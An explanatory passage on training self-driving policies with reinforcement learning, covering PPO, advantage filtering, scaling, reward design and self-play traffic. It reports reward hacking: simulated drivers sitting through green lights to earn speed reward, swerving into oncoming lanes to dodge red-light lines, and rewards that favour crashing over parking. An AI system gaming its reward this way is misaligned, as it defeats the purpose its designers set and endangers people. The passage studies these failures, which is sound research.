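Training penalizes mistakes that far back through the critic, because each round also moves the critic's estimates toward what happened. A common target is the old estimate plus the advantage, which for the second step of the example is 0.3 − 1.22 = −0.92. The critic moves only part of the way there, since it learns from many drives at once. Suppose that after some rounds its estimate for a car that has just pulled out is −0.4, while its estimate for a car still waiting at the junction remains 0.5, because most waiting cars get across safely. Pulling out then immediately produces an error of −0.9, even on a drive where the oncoming car brakes and there is no crash.

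A single crash isn't enough to tell which action was at fault. If the car had made a small, harmless steering correction just before pulling out, that correction would also get an advantage of about −1.17. Over many drives, the same correction is followed by good outcomes about as often as usual, so the error averages out. This takes many crashes, which is one reason rare accidents are hard to learn from.

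### Changing the policy a little at a time

The algorithm now uses the advantages as weights. In the basic method, called the *policy gradient*, it changes the network in the direction

g = average over all recorded steps of ∇log π(a|s) × A

Here ∇log π(a|s) is the direction of change to the network that makes action a more likely in situation s. A positive advantage moves the network in that direction and a negative one moves it the opposite way. The larger the advantage in either direction, the larger the change. The crash makes the car less likely to pull out at the junction and more likely to do something else, but it doesn't show what the car should have done. The network learns which other actions work from later drives.

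Simulated driving takes computing time, so engineers want to use each batch for several updates. However, the advantages describe the policy that did the driving, and they become less reliable as the policy moves away from it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, report that repeated basic updates on the same data often change the policy so much that they ruin it. PPO instead compares the new probability of each action with the old one,

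ratio = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

and maximises the average of

min(ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. GIGAFLOW sets ε to 0.2, so the clipped ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2.

Suppose the policy pulled out with probability 0.30, and the advantage was −1.30. Before the update, the ratio is 1 and the expression equals −1.30. Lowering the probability to 0.24 makes the ratio 0.8 and raises the expression to −1.04. Lowering it further, to 0.15, would raise the first product to −0.65, but the second would stay at −1.04. The expression is the lower of the two, so going below 0.24 gains nothing in this round. If the probability rose to 0.45, the expression would fall to −1.95, because the clip does not limit the penalty for changes in the wrong direction.

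The clip removes the incentive for a large change but does not strictly prevent one, because updates for other situations alter the same network. Each round starts from the probability left by the previous one. If a crash lowered it by a fifth in each of ten rounds, it would fall from 0.30 to about 0.03. PPO usually adds a small bonus for randomness, which discourages the policy from settling on one action too early.

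Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale on which a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. PPO with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. The same method without clipping averaged −0.39, because on one task the policy ended up much worse than the random one it started from.

### Why ordinary driving teaches little

Suppose a car follows a straight road and the critic's estimate stays at 0.5 from step to step. The errors and the advantage are then close to zero. If the advantage is 0.002, this step pushes the network 650 times less than the step in which the other car pulled out. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that such orderly driving came to dominate the data as training progressed. Computing the gradient takes as long for an uneventful step as for a crash.

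Their remedy, *advantage filtering*, discards the steps with small advantages before the update. Each round runs as follows:

1. Drive with the current policy and record every step.
2. Compute the advantage of each step with generalized advantage estimation.
3. Find the largest advantage in the batch, ignoring signs.
4. Update a moving average of this maximum, giving the new figure a weight of 0.25 and the old average a weight of 0.75.
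5. Set the threshold at 1% of the moving average.
6. Discard every step whose advantage, ignoring its sign, is below the threshold.
7. Run the PPO update on the remaining steps.

If the average so far is 5 and the largest advantage in the new batch is 3, the new average is 4.5 and the threshold is 0.045. All three steps before the junction crash pass the filter, but the step on the straight road does not. Because the threshold scales with the largest advantage, engineers don't have to reset it when they change the scale of the rewards.

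The filter discarded about 80% of steps on average, and more than 90% early in training. The policy had mastered very little by then, so the filter is unlikely to have been removing mainly driving it had mastered. A few very large errors probably raised the threshold above nearly everything else. If so, the filter can drop a step that the policy could still learn from, because the step is unimportant compared with the worst crashes.

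Training sped up 2.3-fold, from 0.53 to 1.2 million steps a second. The speedup was less than fivefold because the simulator still produces every step, including the ones the filter discards. If learning time shrinks in proportion to the number of samples, these speeds imply that learning took about 70% of total time before filtering and about 30% after.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also trained versions with and without the filter, using about 30% of the computing budget of their final run. They expected the filter to save time, but were surprised that the version without it also levelled off substantially lower on LAV, a set of test routes in CARLA. In GIGAFLOW itself, that version failed to reach up to 5% of its goals before time ran out. The filtered version had seen more driving by any given hour, which could explain its early lead. This doesn't explain the other version's lower plateau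 as well, so the choice of samples probably matters too.

Experiments outside driving help separate the two effects. *Not All Transitions Matter* (2026) reports that dropping a quarter of the steps at random left PPO's results nearly unchanged in five environments, because steps from the same drive or game are so similar. When more steps were dropped, scores stayed similar but training became less stable. GIGAFLOW drops far more than a quarter, so choosing steps by advantage seems to preserve something that random dropping loses. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar filter, used in an online strategy game, that keeps the 25% of steps with the largest advantages.

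TerraZero uses a softer version. It draws segments of driving at random, with higher odds for those with larger advantages, so uneventful segments can still appear, but rarely do. This overrepresents surprising events, so Wu and colleagues give frequently drawn segments less weight in the update. They argue that when simulation takes little compute, it makes sense to leave some of the driving unused and devote the computing time to the segments the policy learns more from.

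### How much practice a skill takes

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested how skill grows with practice by saving copies of the policy during training and running each copy 100 times on the same problem. An obstruction blocks all but one lane of a highway, and every car has to merge into the open lane on the right. The same policy controls all the cars. The times in the table assume GIGAFLOW's full speed of 4.4 billion transitions an hour.

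| Transitions | Training time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 1.4 minutes | Cars leave their lanes and crash |
| 10⁹ | 14 minutes | Cars drive forward and avoid collisions, but only those on the right get through |
| 5 × 10⁹ | 1.1 hours | Cars begin to merge, but those in the leftmost lane usually fail |
| 10¹⁰ | 2.3 hours | Cars sometimes merge from the leftmost lane, but not reliably |
| 10¹¹ | 23 hours | All cars get through reliably, without incidents |

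Going from sometimes merging to always merging took nine times as much driving as all the training before it. This fits with how the algorithm learns, since fewer attempts produce a large advantage once most of them succeed, and each improvement then needs more driving. A second test, in which road closures forced three streams of traffic to merge without traffic lights, needed 10¹² transitions before every car succeeded reliably.

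More recent experiments also show gains from more practice. Yin and colleagues trained a policy on simple drawn images and found no clear sign that it had stopped improving after 50 billion steps. Rowe and colleagues found that a network trained by pure imitation stopped improving at around 100 million steps, while the same network kept improving when it practised in situations that its own driving had led to.

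An earlier study at the robotaxi company Zoox had already shown large gains from scale. In *Scaling Is All You Need*, Harmel, Paras and colleagues (2023) first trained policies to imitate human drivers in San Francisco and then improved them with PPO over 2.5 billion steps. They combined networks of 0.75, 2.5 and 25 million parameters with 600, 2,000 and 6,000 hours of recorded driving. More data gave better policies, but the largest network beat the medium one only with the full 6,000 hours.

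Imitation gives the policy a good start but leaves the critic untrained, and an untrained critic produces wrong advantage estimates that can undo what the policy has learned. Harmel and colleagues therefore replayed the human drives in their simulator, scored them with their own reward function, and trained the critic on the resulting returns before starting PPO.

The best policy collided or left its route in 0.88% of 10,000 ten-second scenes, compared with 19.85% for the same policy after imitation alone. The 0.88% rate is 64% lower than the best earlier result Harmel and colleagues cite, which was 2.45%. This comparison is imperfect because the earlier figure came from a different company's private data, and because Harmel and colleagues chose the version of their policy that scored best on the same scenes they used to report the result. Their collision check was also strict, counting contact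 with a box drawn around the whole vehicle, including its mirrors.

Even so, 88 failures in 10,000 ten-second scenes is one every 19 minutes of driving. Part of the reason may be that the other cars followed their recorded paths and could not react when the policy drove differently from the human. GIGAFLOW, by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, later used 400 times as many steps and no human driving data. It mainly increased the amount of practice, whereas Harmel and colleagues had increased the amount of recorded data and the size of the network.

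### The critic as a map of danger

A trained critic's estimates also show which situations it has learned to rate as dangerous. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues placed a simulated car at every position on a stretch of road, pointing along the lane, and recorded the critic's estimate at each. In a sharp corner, the estimates were lower at higher speeds. Near another car travelling at 36 km/h, the estimates for a stationary car were low in front of the other car, which would hit it, while those for a faster car were low behind the other car, which it would hit. The estimates were lower when the difference in speed was larger.

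The critic's estimate can also fall when the policy's action does not change. In one of the researchers' examples, a speeding car approaches a line of vehicles waiting at a red light. This lowers the estimated value for a waiting car, but if that car cannot escape, no action would help.

The critic's estimate depends on what the critic observes. When Yin and colleagues deleted road users from scenes, only the critic trained on object lists responded to road users who were completely hidden, the same pattern as in the braking. A real car could not rely on that critic's warnings at a blind corner.

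The critic also can't learn about dangers that the simulator never produced. The policy gradient is an average over recorded steps, so a crash that never happened in training contributes nothing to it, however severe it would be on a real road. Filtering can't help, because it only selects among the recorded steps. In an unfamiliar situation, the critic still outputs a number, based on whatever the situation has in common with those it trained on.

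For example, GIGAFLOW's cap on sideways acceleration lets a car take a bend with a radius of 20 metres at up to 32 km/h. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, a real car would start to slide at about 16 km/h. At 25 km/h, the critic would not give the icy bend a lower value than a dry one, because no car slid off the road there in training and the critic's observations don't distinguish ice from dry tarmac.

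## What the reward says a crash costs

Training favours whatever earns the highest return, so engineers have to decide, in numbers, how bad a crash is compared with arriving late. They usually do this indirectly, by giving points for progress and taking points away for crashes. The ratio between the two sets how much crash risk the policy will take to make progress.

### The price of a waypoint

In the Tartu study, a car earns 0.25 each time it reaches a *waypoint*, a marked point on its route. A collision with another vehicle costs it

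C × (1 + 0.1v)

where v is its speed in metres per second and C is a weight between 0 and 1. At C = 1 and 10 m/s, a collision costs 2 points, as much as eight waypoints earn. Suppose the car can squeeze through a gap in oncoming traffic to reach a waypoint it would otherwise miss, and p is the extra probability of a crash. Squeezing through pays off on average as long as

p × 2 < 0.25

If the car can keep driving after a crash, a policy that maximises this reward will therefore increase its crash risk by up to 12.5 percentage points to reach one waypoint.

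In the Tartu simulator, a collision ends the drive for any car with C of 0.5 or more, so the car also loses what it would have earned later. If a car crashes while heading for one waypoint with seven more to come, it loses the 2 points for the collision, the 0.25 it was about to earn and the 1.75 after that, or 4 points in all. This halves the acceptable risk to 6.25%. If only the last waypoint is left, the car loses 2.25 points and the acceptable risk is 11%. Ending the drive deters a car only to the extent that it would earn more by continuing. If engineers subtracted one point for every second on the road, a car far from its goal might do best to crash at once.

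For a car with C = 0.1, a collision at 10 m/s reduces the reward by 0.2, which is less than reaching a waypoint adds, and doesn't end the drive. Even a certain crash can therefore increase the total reward. The researchers want some drivers like this in the simulator, so they give each car random reward weights, which the policy receives as an input. Late in training, 49% of collisions involved a car with C below 0.1, compared with the 19% expected if C made no difference.

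The weight for leaving the road had a narrower effect. Cars with a weight below about 0.25 hit the road's edge more often, but above that the weight made no difference. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* suggests that a car gains little by hitting the edge, so even a modest penalty is enough to discourage it. The exact size of the penalty matters most where a risky manoeuvre saves time.

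### GIGAFLOW's nine terms

The Tartu reward is adapted from GIGAFLOW's, which adds up nine terms. At the start of each episode, every car draws most of its reward weights from the ranges below.

| Term | What it does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Pays 1 for each waypoint and for the final goal | Fixed, but the car must come within 2 to 12 m |
| Collision | Costs the weight plus 0.1 × speed in m/s | 0 to 3 |
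| Off-road | Costs the weight | 0 to 3 |
| Comfort | Costs the weight for each limit on acceleration or jerk exceeded in a step | 0 to 0.1 |
| Lane | Pays a little for driving centred and parallel to the lane, and costs more for driving against traffic | Up to 0.025 |
| Velocity | Pays a little for moving along the lane faster than 2.5 m/s | Fixed at 0.0025 per second |
| Reverse | Costs a little for driving backward | Up to 0.0075 per second |
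| Stop line | Costs the weight for crossing on red | 0 to 1 |
| Time | Costs a tiny amount, except when the car is stationary | Fixed at 0.000025 per second |

The most careful GIGAFLOW driver loses 4 points in a collision at 10 m/s, as many as it gains by reaching four waypoints. The part of the penalty that depends on speed isn't multiplied by the collision weight C, so even the most reckless driver loses 1 point at that speed. In the Tartu version, C multiplies the speed part too, so a driver with C = 0 loses no points for crashing.

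The reward terms also trade off against one another. Braking at 4.5 m/s² exceeds a comfort limit, and a driver with a comfort weight of 0.1 who brakes that hard for three seconds, or ten steps, loses about 1 point. If that driver's collision weight is 0, the driver loses no more points for a collision at 10 m/s than for the braking that would have avoided it.

Engineers can change the weights without retraining the policy. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that a lower red-light weight made the policy more likely to run red lights, and that a car with a low enough lane-following weight would make a U-turn to reach a goal behind it. In their long simulated test drives, they gave every car the highest collision weight, and the cars averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents.

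### Why a long red light is worth running

Because of the discount, waiting lowers the return even when the reward doesn't penalise it. Suppose the discount is 0.99 per second, and a goal that gives 1 point is 20 seconds beyond a red light. If the car runs the light, the goal's discounted value is 0.99²⁰, or 0.82 points. If the car first waits 60 seconds, the value is 0.99⁸⁰, or 0.45, so running the light gains 0.37. If the wait is only 10 seconds, the value is 0.74 and running the light gains 0.08.

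If crossing on red carries a 0.2-point penalty and no crash risk, the best policy runs the long light and waits at the short one. The incentive to run a light grows with the number of goals ahead, since waiting delays all of them.

GIGAFLOW's own discount works out to about 0.997 per second. This reduces the same two savings to 0.17 and 0.03, still enough to tempt drivers with a low red-light weight. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore kept red lights to 10 seconds or less during training. They write that with such short waits, drivers with a substantial red-light weight never have a reason to run a red light.

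In the benchmarks, the policy sometimes met much longer red lights and still waited. The researchers attribute this to the policy being reactive. It has no memory, so a car that has waited 40 seconds observes much the same thing as one that has just stopped. A policy with memory could detect that a light has stayed red unusually long, so the cap might not work as well for it.

### Simpler rewards

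The simplest reward for a trip would be +1 for arriving, −1 for crashing and 0 otherwise. A car that steers at random almost never arrives, so at first it would learn only from crashes. A parked car scores 0, which is better than the average score of a car that crashes on more than half its trips, as every car does early in training. The policy could easily learn to stay parked. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) points out a similar flaw in an earlier driving reward that penalised only collisions and leaving the road. In traffic that reacts to the car, the best policy under that reward would have been never to move.

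Engineers usually add terms that reward good driving along the way. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a typical set, with rewards for distance along the lane and for speed, a penalty for straying from the lane's centre, and a final reward or penalty for finishing or crashing. The terms along the way let the policy learn from every step, but they can create loopholes.

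Jaeger and colleagues found a flaw in the reward of Roach, a well-known driving policy trained with PPO in CARLA. Roach earns points for matching the speed, position and heading that a set of hand-written rules considers ideal. At a red light the ideal speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward. CARLA's lights are often red for a long time and green only briefly. Some of the policies learned to sit through the green and wait for the next red, which earned a high reward with no risk of collision. Many stopped doing this with more training, but they still slowed down as they approached green lights, presumably to catch a red.

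*Reward hacking* means earning the reward as written while defeating its purpose. A car can also do this by stalling. Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026) looked for stalling in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, where they steered simulated cars by scores for speed and acceleration.

CaRL replaces the sum of terms with progress along the route:

reward = percentage of the route completed in this step × soft penalties − T

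Each soft penalty is a factor between 0 and 1. The factor is 0 when the car is on the wrong side of the road, falls as the car speeds or drifts from the lane's centre, and is 0.5 for 50 seconds after a near miss. T is 1 when a collision or red-light violation ends the drive, and 0 at every other step. The whole route is worth 100 points, so a car can't earn more by taking longer.

At the trained policy's average speed of 16 km/h, a crash halfway along a one-kilometre route reduces the discounted return by about 5.6 points, which is the 4.6 or so still to be earned on the road ahead plus T. Without discounting, the loss would be 51 points, the remaining 50 plus T. CaRL discounts rewards by a factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, so a reward 30 seconds away counts for only 5% of its value.

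Jaeger and colleagues measured a *driving score*, the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction. When each update used 256 recorded steps, the policy trained with Roach's reward scored 34 and the one trained with the simple reward scored 21. With 1,024 steps per update, the simple reward's policy rose to 38. The Roach reward's policy fell to 2 because it had learned not to drive on many routes, where it still collected reward for position and heading. Large updates let engineers spread training over many machines. After 300 million steps, the simple reward's policy scored 64, compared with 22 for Roach with its published settings and 73 for a rule-based driver that had inside information about the test scenarios. All of these drivers received perfect information about their surroundings, and none drove a real car.

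Jaeger and colleagues had to change the reward when they moved to nuPlan, a simulator in which every drive lasts 15 seconds. A car could finish its route early and then had no more reward to lose, so the policies drove aggressively for quick progress and took less care to avoid collisions. The researchers added a bonus for every step the drive continued, worth up to 60 of the 100 points in total.

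They also tried a nuPlan reward that added up progress, speed-limit compliance, comfort and distance from danger in the same proportions as nuPlan's own score. With twice the training, it raised the score by about 2.5 points. A similar reward made driving worse in CARLA, where cars could stand still and get the full reward for everything except progress. In nuPlan, cars start at the speed of the recorded human driver, so they can't avoid driving.

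### Traffic rules in Tartu

The Tartu researchers examined which traffic rules their policies had learned from a reward that covers few of them. Their map of the city has 436 kilometres of lanes. Each episode lasted 20 to 40 seconds and placed 32 vehicles, from bicycles to buses, in an area 200 metres square with parked cars and pedestrians on fixed paths.

The Tartu researchers trained two networks of about 600,000 adjustable numbers each, a tenth of GIGAFLOW's size, for 8 to 10 days on a single GPU. One was a simple network with memory, which drove for the equivalent of 630 years. The other was a *transformer*, a type of network that weighs every part of its input against every other part, and it drove for 57 years. GIGAFLOW's policy had driven for about 9,500 years. Both Tartu networks did far worse than GIGAFLOW's policy on standard benchmarks. The first three rows show driving scores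 in CARLA, and the last shows the share of recorded Waymo scenes that ended in a collision.

| Benchmark | Simple network | Transformer | GIGAFLOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA leaderboard test routes | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| LAV | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| Longest6 | 18 | 23 | 92 |
| Waymax, collisions | 4.3% | 2.2% | 0.43% |

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because GIGAFLOW also trained on CARLA's maps, with far more driving and a larger network. The Tartu cars left their route in 45% of the CARLA scenarios, usually by taking the wrong direction at a junction, and got stuck in 17%.

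Crashes explain little of the gap in CARLA. The transformer had 15 collisions with vehicles and one with a pedestrian across the three benchmarks, a rate broadly similar to GIGAFLOW's. The transformer lost most of its points for breaking rules. Most of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected came from the mismatch with CARLA's rules, but the other 16% were reward hacking. The Tartu simulator's stop line covers only the car's own lane, so the cars avoided it by swerving into the oncoming lane.

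The weights help to explain why this increased the reward. At the highest setting, the policy loses 1 point for touching the line and 0.25 points for each second it drives against the traffic, so a one-second detour loses a quarter as much. As far as the Tartu researchers could tell, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues modelled traffic lights in a very similar way. Yet their policy hardly ever ran a red light in CARLA, and nobody has explained the difference.

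The researchers gave no penalty for driving past stop signs or yield signs, because the Tartu map doesn't distinguish between them and yield signs are much more common. They watched 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA. In 62% of them, the car had no one to yield to. In 24%, it yielded but stopped before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it didn't stop and created a dangerous situation.

The researchers also built 63 situations in which one car on a main road and another on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. No collisions occurred, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases, although the other car was behind a yield line. Hiding the line from the policy changed the outcome in only one situation. The cars had learned to avoid each other without learning who has priority. That works when the same policy drives both cars, but a human driver on the main road may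 not expect to need to brake.

The results for crosswalks were similar. In 64 situations with a pedestrian waiting to cross, the cars stopped in 39%. When the pedestrian was already walking, the cars stopped in 14% of cases, passed behind the pedestrian in 71% and passed in front in 15%. The reward penalised collisions but had no term for stopping for pedestrians, and passing close behind someone avoids a collision without losing much time.

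Some rules did emerge without their own reward term. When a car had to turn but started in the wrong lane, it changed lanes first in 127 of 128 situations, though for left turns it often did so only one to three seconds before the turn. Being in the correct lane helps a car reach its next waypoint safely, so the general reward terms were enough to produce this behavior.

### Working out the price in advance

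Engineers can check how heavily a reward penalizes crashes before they train a policy on it. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that trained driving policies by reinforcement learning and analyzed nine of the rewards in detail. They compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher score.

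For the other two, they calculated how often a car could crash before driving scored no better than staying parked. If p is the probability of arriving at which the two score the same, the number of trips per crash is

p/(1 − p) + 0.5

The fraction is the number of completed trips per crash, and the 0.5 is the half trip before the crash. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car would have been acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States do.

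Newer rewards don't do much better on this test. The table counts only the main terms, assumes a speed of 10 m/s and leaves out discounting, as Knox and colleagues do.

| Reward | Completed trip | Crash halfway | Parked | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for arriving, −1 for crashing | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.5 trips per crash |
| Tartu, C = 1, eight waypoints | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 trip per crash |
| GIGAFLOW, most careful weights, four goals | 4 | −2 | 0 | 1 trip per crash |
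| CaRL in CARLA | 100 | 49 | 0 | None: crashing beats parking |

The US average is one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres. To require that rate on 10-kilometre trips, engineers would have to change the +1/−1 reward so that the penalty for a crash is about 80,000 times the reward for arriving. An untrained policy given that penalty from the start would probably learn to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves.

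GIGAFLOW's cars drove 3 million kilometres between incidents, even though the crash penalty in their reward was low enough to make a crash on every trip acceptable. A skilled car can usually avoid a crash with almost no loss of progress, so it does this even when the penalty is modest. The test is therefore a poor predictor of crash rates in ordinary traffic. The size of the penalty should matter more when safety means giving up a lot of progress, for example in fog that calls for walking pace, or on an icy night when the sensible choice is to stay home. Benchmarks contain few such cases.

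Knox and colleagues also objected that 13 of the 19 papers rewarded a particular way of driving as well as its results. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving over for a pedestrian. Knox and colleagues recommend rewarding only outcomes. CaRL mostly does this, but it keeps a penalty for leaving the lane's centre because the policy ignored lanes without it. All eight research groups that described how they had set their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the policy behaved well. A reward tuned this way may fit only the situations in which the engineers observed the policy.

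Even a simple reward for progress can fail to reflect what passengers want. A taxi that always drops its passengers halfway earns the same reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though most passengers would prefer the cancellations. Knox and colleagues propose expressing every outcome in money, including the risk of death, which the US Department of Transportation valued at $11.6 million per life in 2020. If a kilometre of travel is worth a dollar, one death would cancel out the reward for 11.6 million kilometres. The price may still be wrong, but people outside the project can see it and argue about it.

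### Repairing a reward

The most direct repair is to add the missing terms to the reward. The Tartu researchers propose a penalty for driving through a junction on a red light, whichever lane the car came from, and another for passing a pedestrian who is waiting to cross. There is some evidence that new terms change which parts of the scene a policy gives weight to. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) compared policies that differed only in their reward and found that these weights depended on what the reward contained.

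Each new term needs a test that a computer can apply, and some rules are hard to test this way. The Tartu researchers haven't found a general way to compute whether a car yielded at a stop line. Each new term also needs a weight, which sets how it trades off against the others. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) proposes ranking the objectives instead of adding them up. If safety strictly outranks progress, no number of waypoints can make up for extra crash risk. But all driving carries some risk, so a strict ranking would need a threshold below which the risk counts as zero, and choosing it means deciding again how much risk to accept for the sake of progress.

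Another option is to learn the reward from people. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trains a policy on a hand-written reward. People then compare that policy's behaviour with a reference policy's, and the method corrects the reward only at the steps that wrongly earned a high score, which keeps whatever the engineers got right.

Rewards that come from people can have loopholes too. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two in a driving score built from human ratings of planned paths. The score checks a plan only at three and five seconds, so the path in between can deviate without affecting the score. It also takes the best match among up to three rated paths, so a policy can learn to aim for the easiest one to match. For training, the researchers checked the plan at every second from one to five and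 replaced the best match with a weighted average whose weights the policy can't influence. A more basic problem, raised by Knox and colleagues, is that there is no obvious way to tell whether a learned reward is correct without already knowing the right one.

The Tartu researchers also expect larger networks and longer training to help. More practice should reduce wrong turns and collisions, which the reward already penalises. It is less likely to stop cars from driving around a red-light line, because doing so scores more points than touching the line. There is also no reason to expect more practice alone to teach a car to wait its turn at a yield line. For rules like these, the researchers suggest combining self-play with human driving data.

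## Learning among other drivers

A car alone on the road can learn to keep to its lane, but not to merge, overtake or give way. Learning those skills in simulation requires other road users, and engineers have to decide what controls them. They can replay recordings of real drivers, write rules, train a network to imitate people, or let copies of the policy drive every car. GIGAFLOW uses the last method, called *self-play*. None of the four gives the policy practice with real people, and each leaves out a different part of that experience.

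### Four kinds of traffic

In *log replay*, one car learns while all other road users repeat movements recorded in real traffic. The traffic is realistic until the learning car does something the recorded driver didn't do. Suppose the recorded car crossed a junction at 10 m/s with another car 15 metres behind it. If the learning car crosses at 5 m/s, the car behind still follows its recording, closes the gap at 5 m/s and hits the learning car three seconds later. The policy loses points for being careful. It also can't learn how other drivers would respond to it, because the recorded cars don't react.

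Policies trained with log replay can still do well on tests that use log replay. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained some policies only against recorded traffic. These policies caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3% of test scenes with recorded traffic, but in 0.8 to 1.2% when copies of the policy drove all the cars.

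Rule-based drivers do react. A common rule is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets a car's acceleration from its speed v and the gap s to the vehicle ahead:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

Here a is the maximum acceleration, v₀ is the desired speed and s* is the safety margin. Take a = 2 m/s², v₀ = 15 m/s and a fixed s* of 15 metres. A car driving at 10 m/s with a 20-metre gap accelerates at about 0.5 m/s². If another car cuts in and the gap shrinks to 10 metres, it brakes at about 2.9 m/s².

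A policy that trains among such cars can learn that cutting in is safe, because the car behind reliably brakes. IDM also responds only to the vehicle ahead on its path. That path is the middle of a lane in nuPlan and the recorded driver's path in Waymax. These cars don't steer around hazards, and they may drive into a car beside them because it isn't ahead of them.

Networks trained to imitate traffic react and move more like people, but their errors compound, as is common in imitation learning. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* reports that the best models in Waymo's 2024 competition for simulated traffic had a collision rate of about 4% and left the road 1 to 2% of the time. The people in the recordings almost never crashed or left the road. A policy that trains among these models loses points for crashes the models cause.

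When copies of the policy drive all the cars, every car reacts to the others, and no one needs to write rules or collect recordings. Each car also learns, so a simulated street with 100 cars produces 100 drives' worth of experience, compared with one in log replay. But the policy is never exposed to human driving habits.

### One network drives everyone

At every step, GIGAFLOW builds a separate observation for each road user, runs all the observations through the same network and moves all the road users at once. Although they share a network, each road user receives its own reward and earns nothing for helping others. The collision penalty applies regardless of fault, so a car loses points even when another road user hits it, which gives it a reason to drive defensively.

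Each world starts with between 1 and 150 road users at random positions, each with a destination and up to three waypoints on the way. Their lengths vary from 0.8 to 7 metres and their widths from 0.8 to 3 metres, so the same network has to adjust its driving to sizes ranging from a pedestrian to a delivery truck. In one test, a slender vehicle squeezed past an obstacle, a compact one made a U-turn, and a larger one turned around in three moves.

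A road user doesn't observe its neighbours' destinations, their acceleration or the reward weights that make some of them cautious and others reckless. The listed observations don't include indicator lights either. Two identical cars may approach a junction at the same speed, and one may turn across the policy's path while the other goes straight on. The policy can only observe how they move and leave enough room for either manoeuvre.

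Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also deliberately impair some of the drivers. Up to 5% of road users occasionally can't see other vehicles, which models inattention and blind spots. Up to 10% brake sharply at arbitrary moments. The impaired cars look like any others and drive normally between lapses, so other drivers can't tell in advance which ones to avoid. The researchers leave the impaired cars' own drives out of the training data, so the network learns only from the unimpaired cars, including their encounters with impaired ones.

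At the start of training, all the cars steer at random. Every car always runs the current network, so the traffic becomes more competent as the policy does, and nobody has to design a series of harder exercises. Once cars stop crashing into each other at every junction, traffic starts to flow and new problems arise, such as joining a moving queue. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues saw cars take turns at merges, work their way through congested roundabouts, and turn around to avoid an accident blocking the road.

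Competent traffic probably also makes some emergencies rarer. Well-driven cars seldom move into each other's path, so late in training the impaired and reckless drivers may be the main source of emergencies.

To test whether the policy had learned to respond to other drivers, the researchers staged each scene twice, with a nearby car behaving predictably in one version and unexpectedly in the other. When the car ahead stopped, the policy overtook it. When a car behind accelerated towards it, the policy moved briefly into the oncoming lane to get out of the way. It turned left across oncoming traffic if the approaching car yielded, and waited if it didn't.

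### GIGAFLOW among other kinds of traffic

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy *zero-shot*, meaning without further training, on three benchmarks where the other vehicles were not copies of it. All scores in the table are out of 100.

| Benchmark | Other vehicles | GIGAFLOW | Best earlier driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three sets of routes | Rule-based, with staged surprises | 94.7 | 88.3 |
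| nuPlan | Rule-based, following lane centres | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | Rule-based, following recorded paths | 99.16 | 94.3 |

It is impressive that a single policy beat all the earlier drivers, because each of them had been built or trained for the benchmark it was tested on. The benchmarks even have different criteria for good driving. For example, CARLA penalizes running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting a vehicle, while nuPlan doesn't penalize it at all.

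The result is a little weaker than it looks for two reasons. Waymax has no overall score, so the researchers made one by multiplying the distance driven, as a share of the human driver's distance and capped at 100%, by the share of scenes without a collision or a departure from the road. The paper also describes the policy as driving among human drivers in recorded scenes. The scenes and, in Waymax, the paths came from people, but IDM set the other vehicles' speeds. The policy had never met IDM cars in training, so the tests do show how it handles unfamiliar traffic, but not how it drives among people.

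The researchers examined all 187 collisions that the policy had in 44,097 Waymax scenes. They attributed 55.6% to unavoidable behaviour by the IDM cars, such as swerving directly into the policy's car. In another 41.7%, the scene began with the policy's car already touching something, usually a pedestrian. The remaining 2.7%, or five collisions, were avoidable and the policy's fault, though other factors also contributed, such as errors in the recorded data. One of the five happened as the policy tried to escape an IDM car approaching fast from behind.

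The nuPlan results were similar. Of 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes, the researchers attributed nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to pedestrians who walked into the car without reacting to it, and two to other vehicles running red lights. They judged fault themselves but published videos of every incident so others can check.

For the highest-scoring policies on these benchmarks, the remaining errors therefore reflect the traffic more than the policy. A simulator can't be used to distinguish a very good driver from an excellent one when over half the collisions it records come from unrealistic swerving.

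### The 17.5 years between incidents

In a separate long-running test, copies of the policy made up all the traffic. They averaged more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents. An incident was any collision or departure from the road. The average speed was about 20 km/h. Each drive lasted ten minutes, so 17.5 years is about 920,000 separate drives.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues changed the simulator for this test, mostly in ways that make driving easier.

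| Setting | Training | Long-running test |
|---|---|---|
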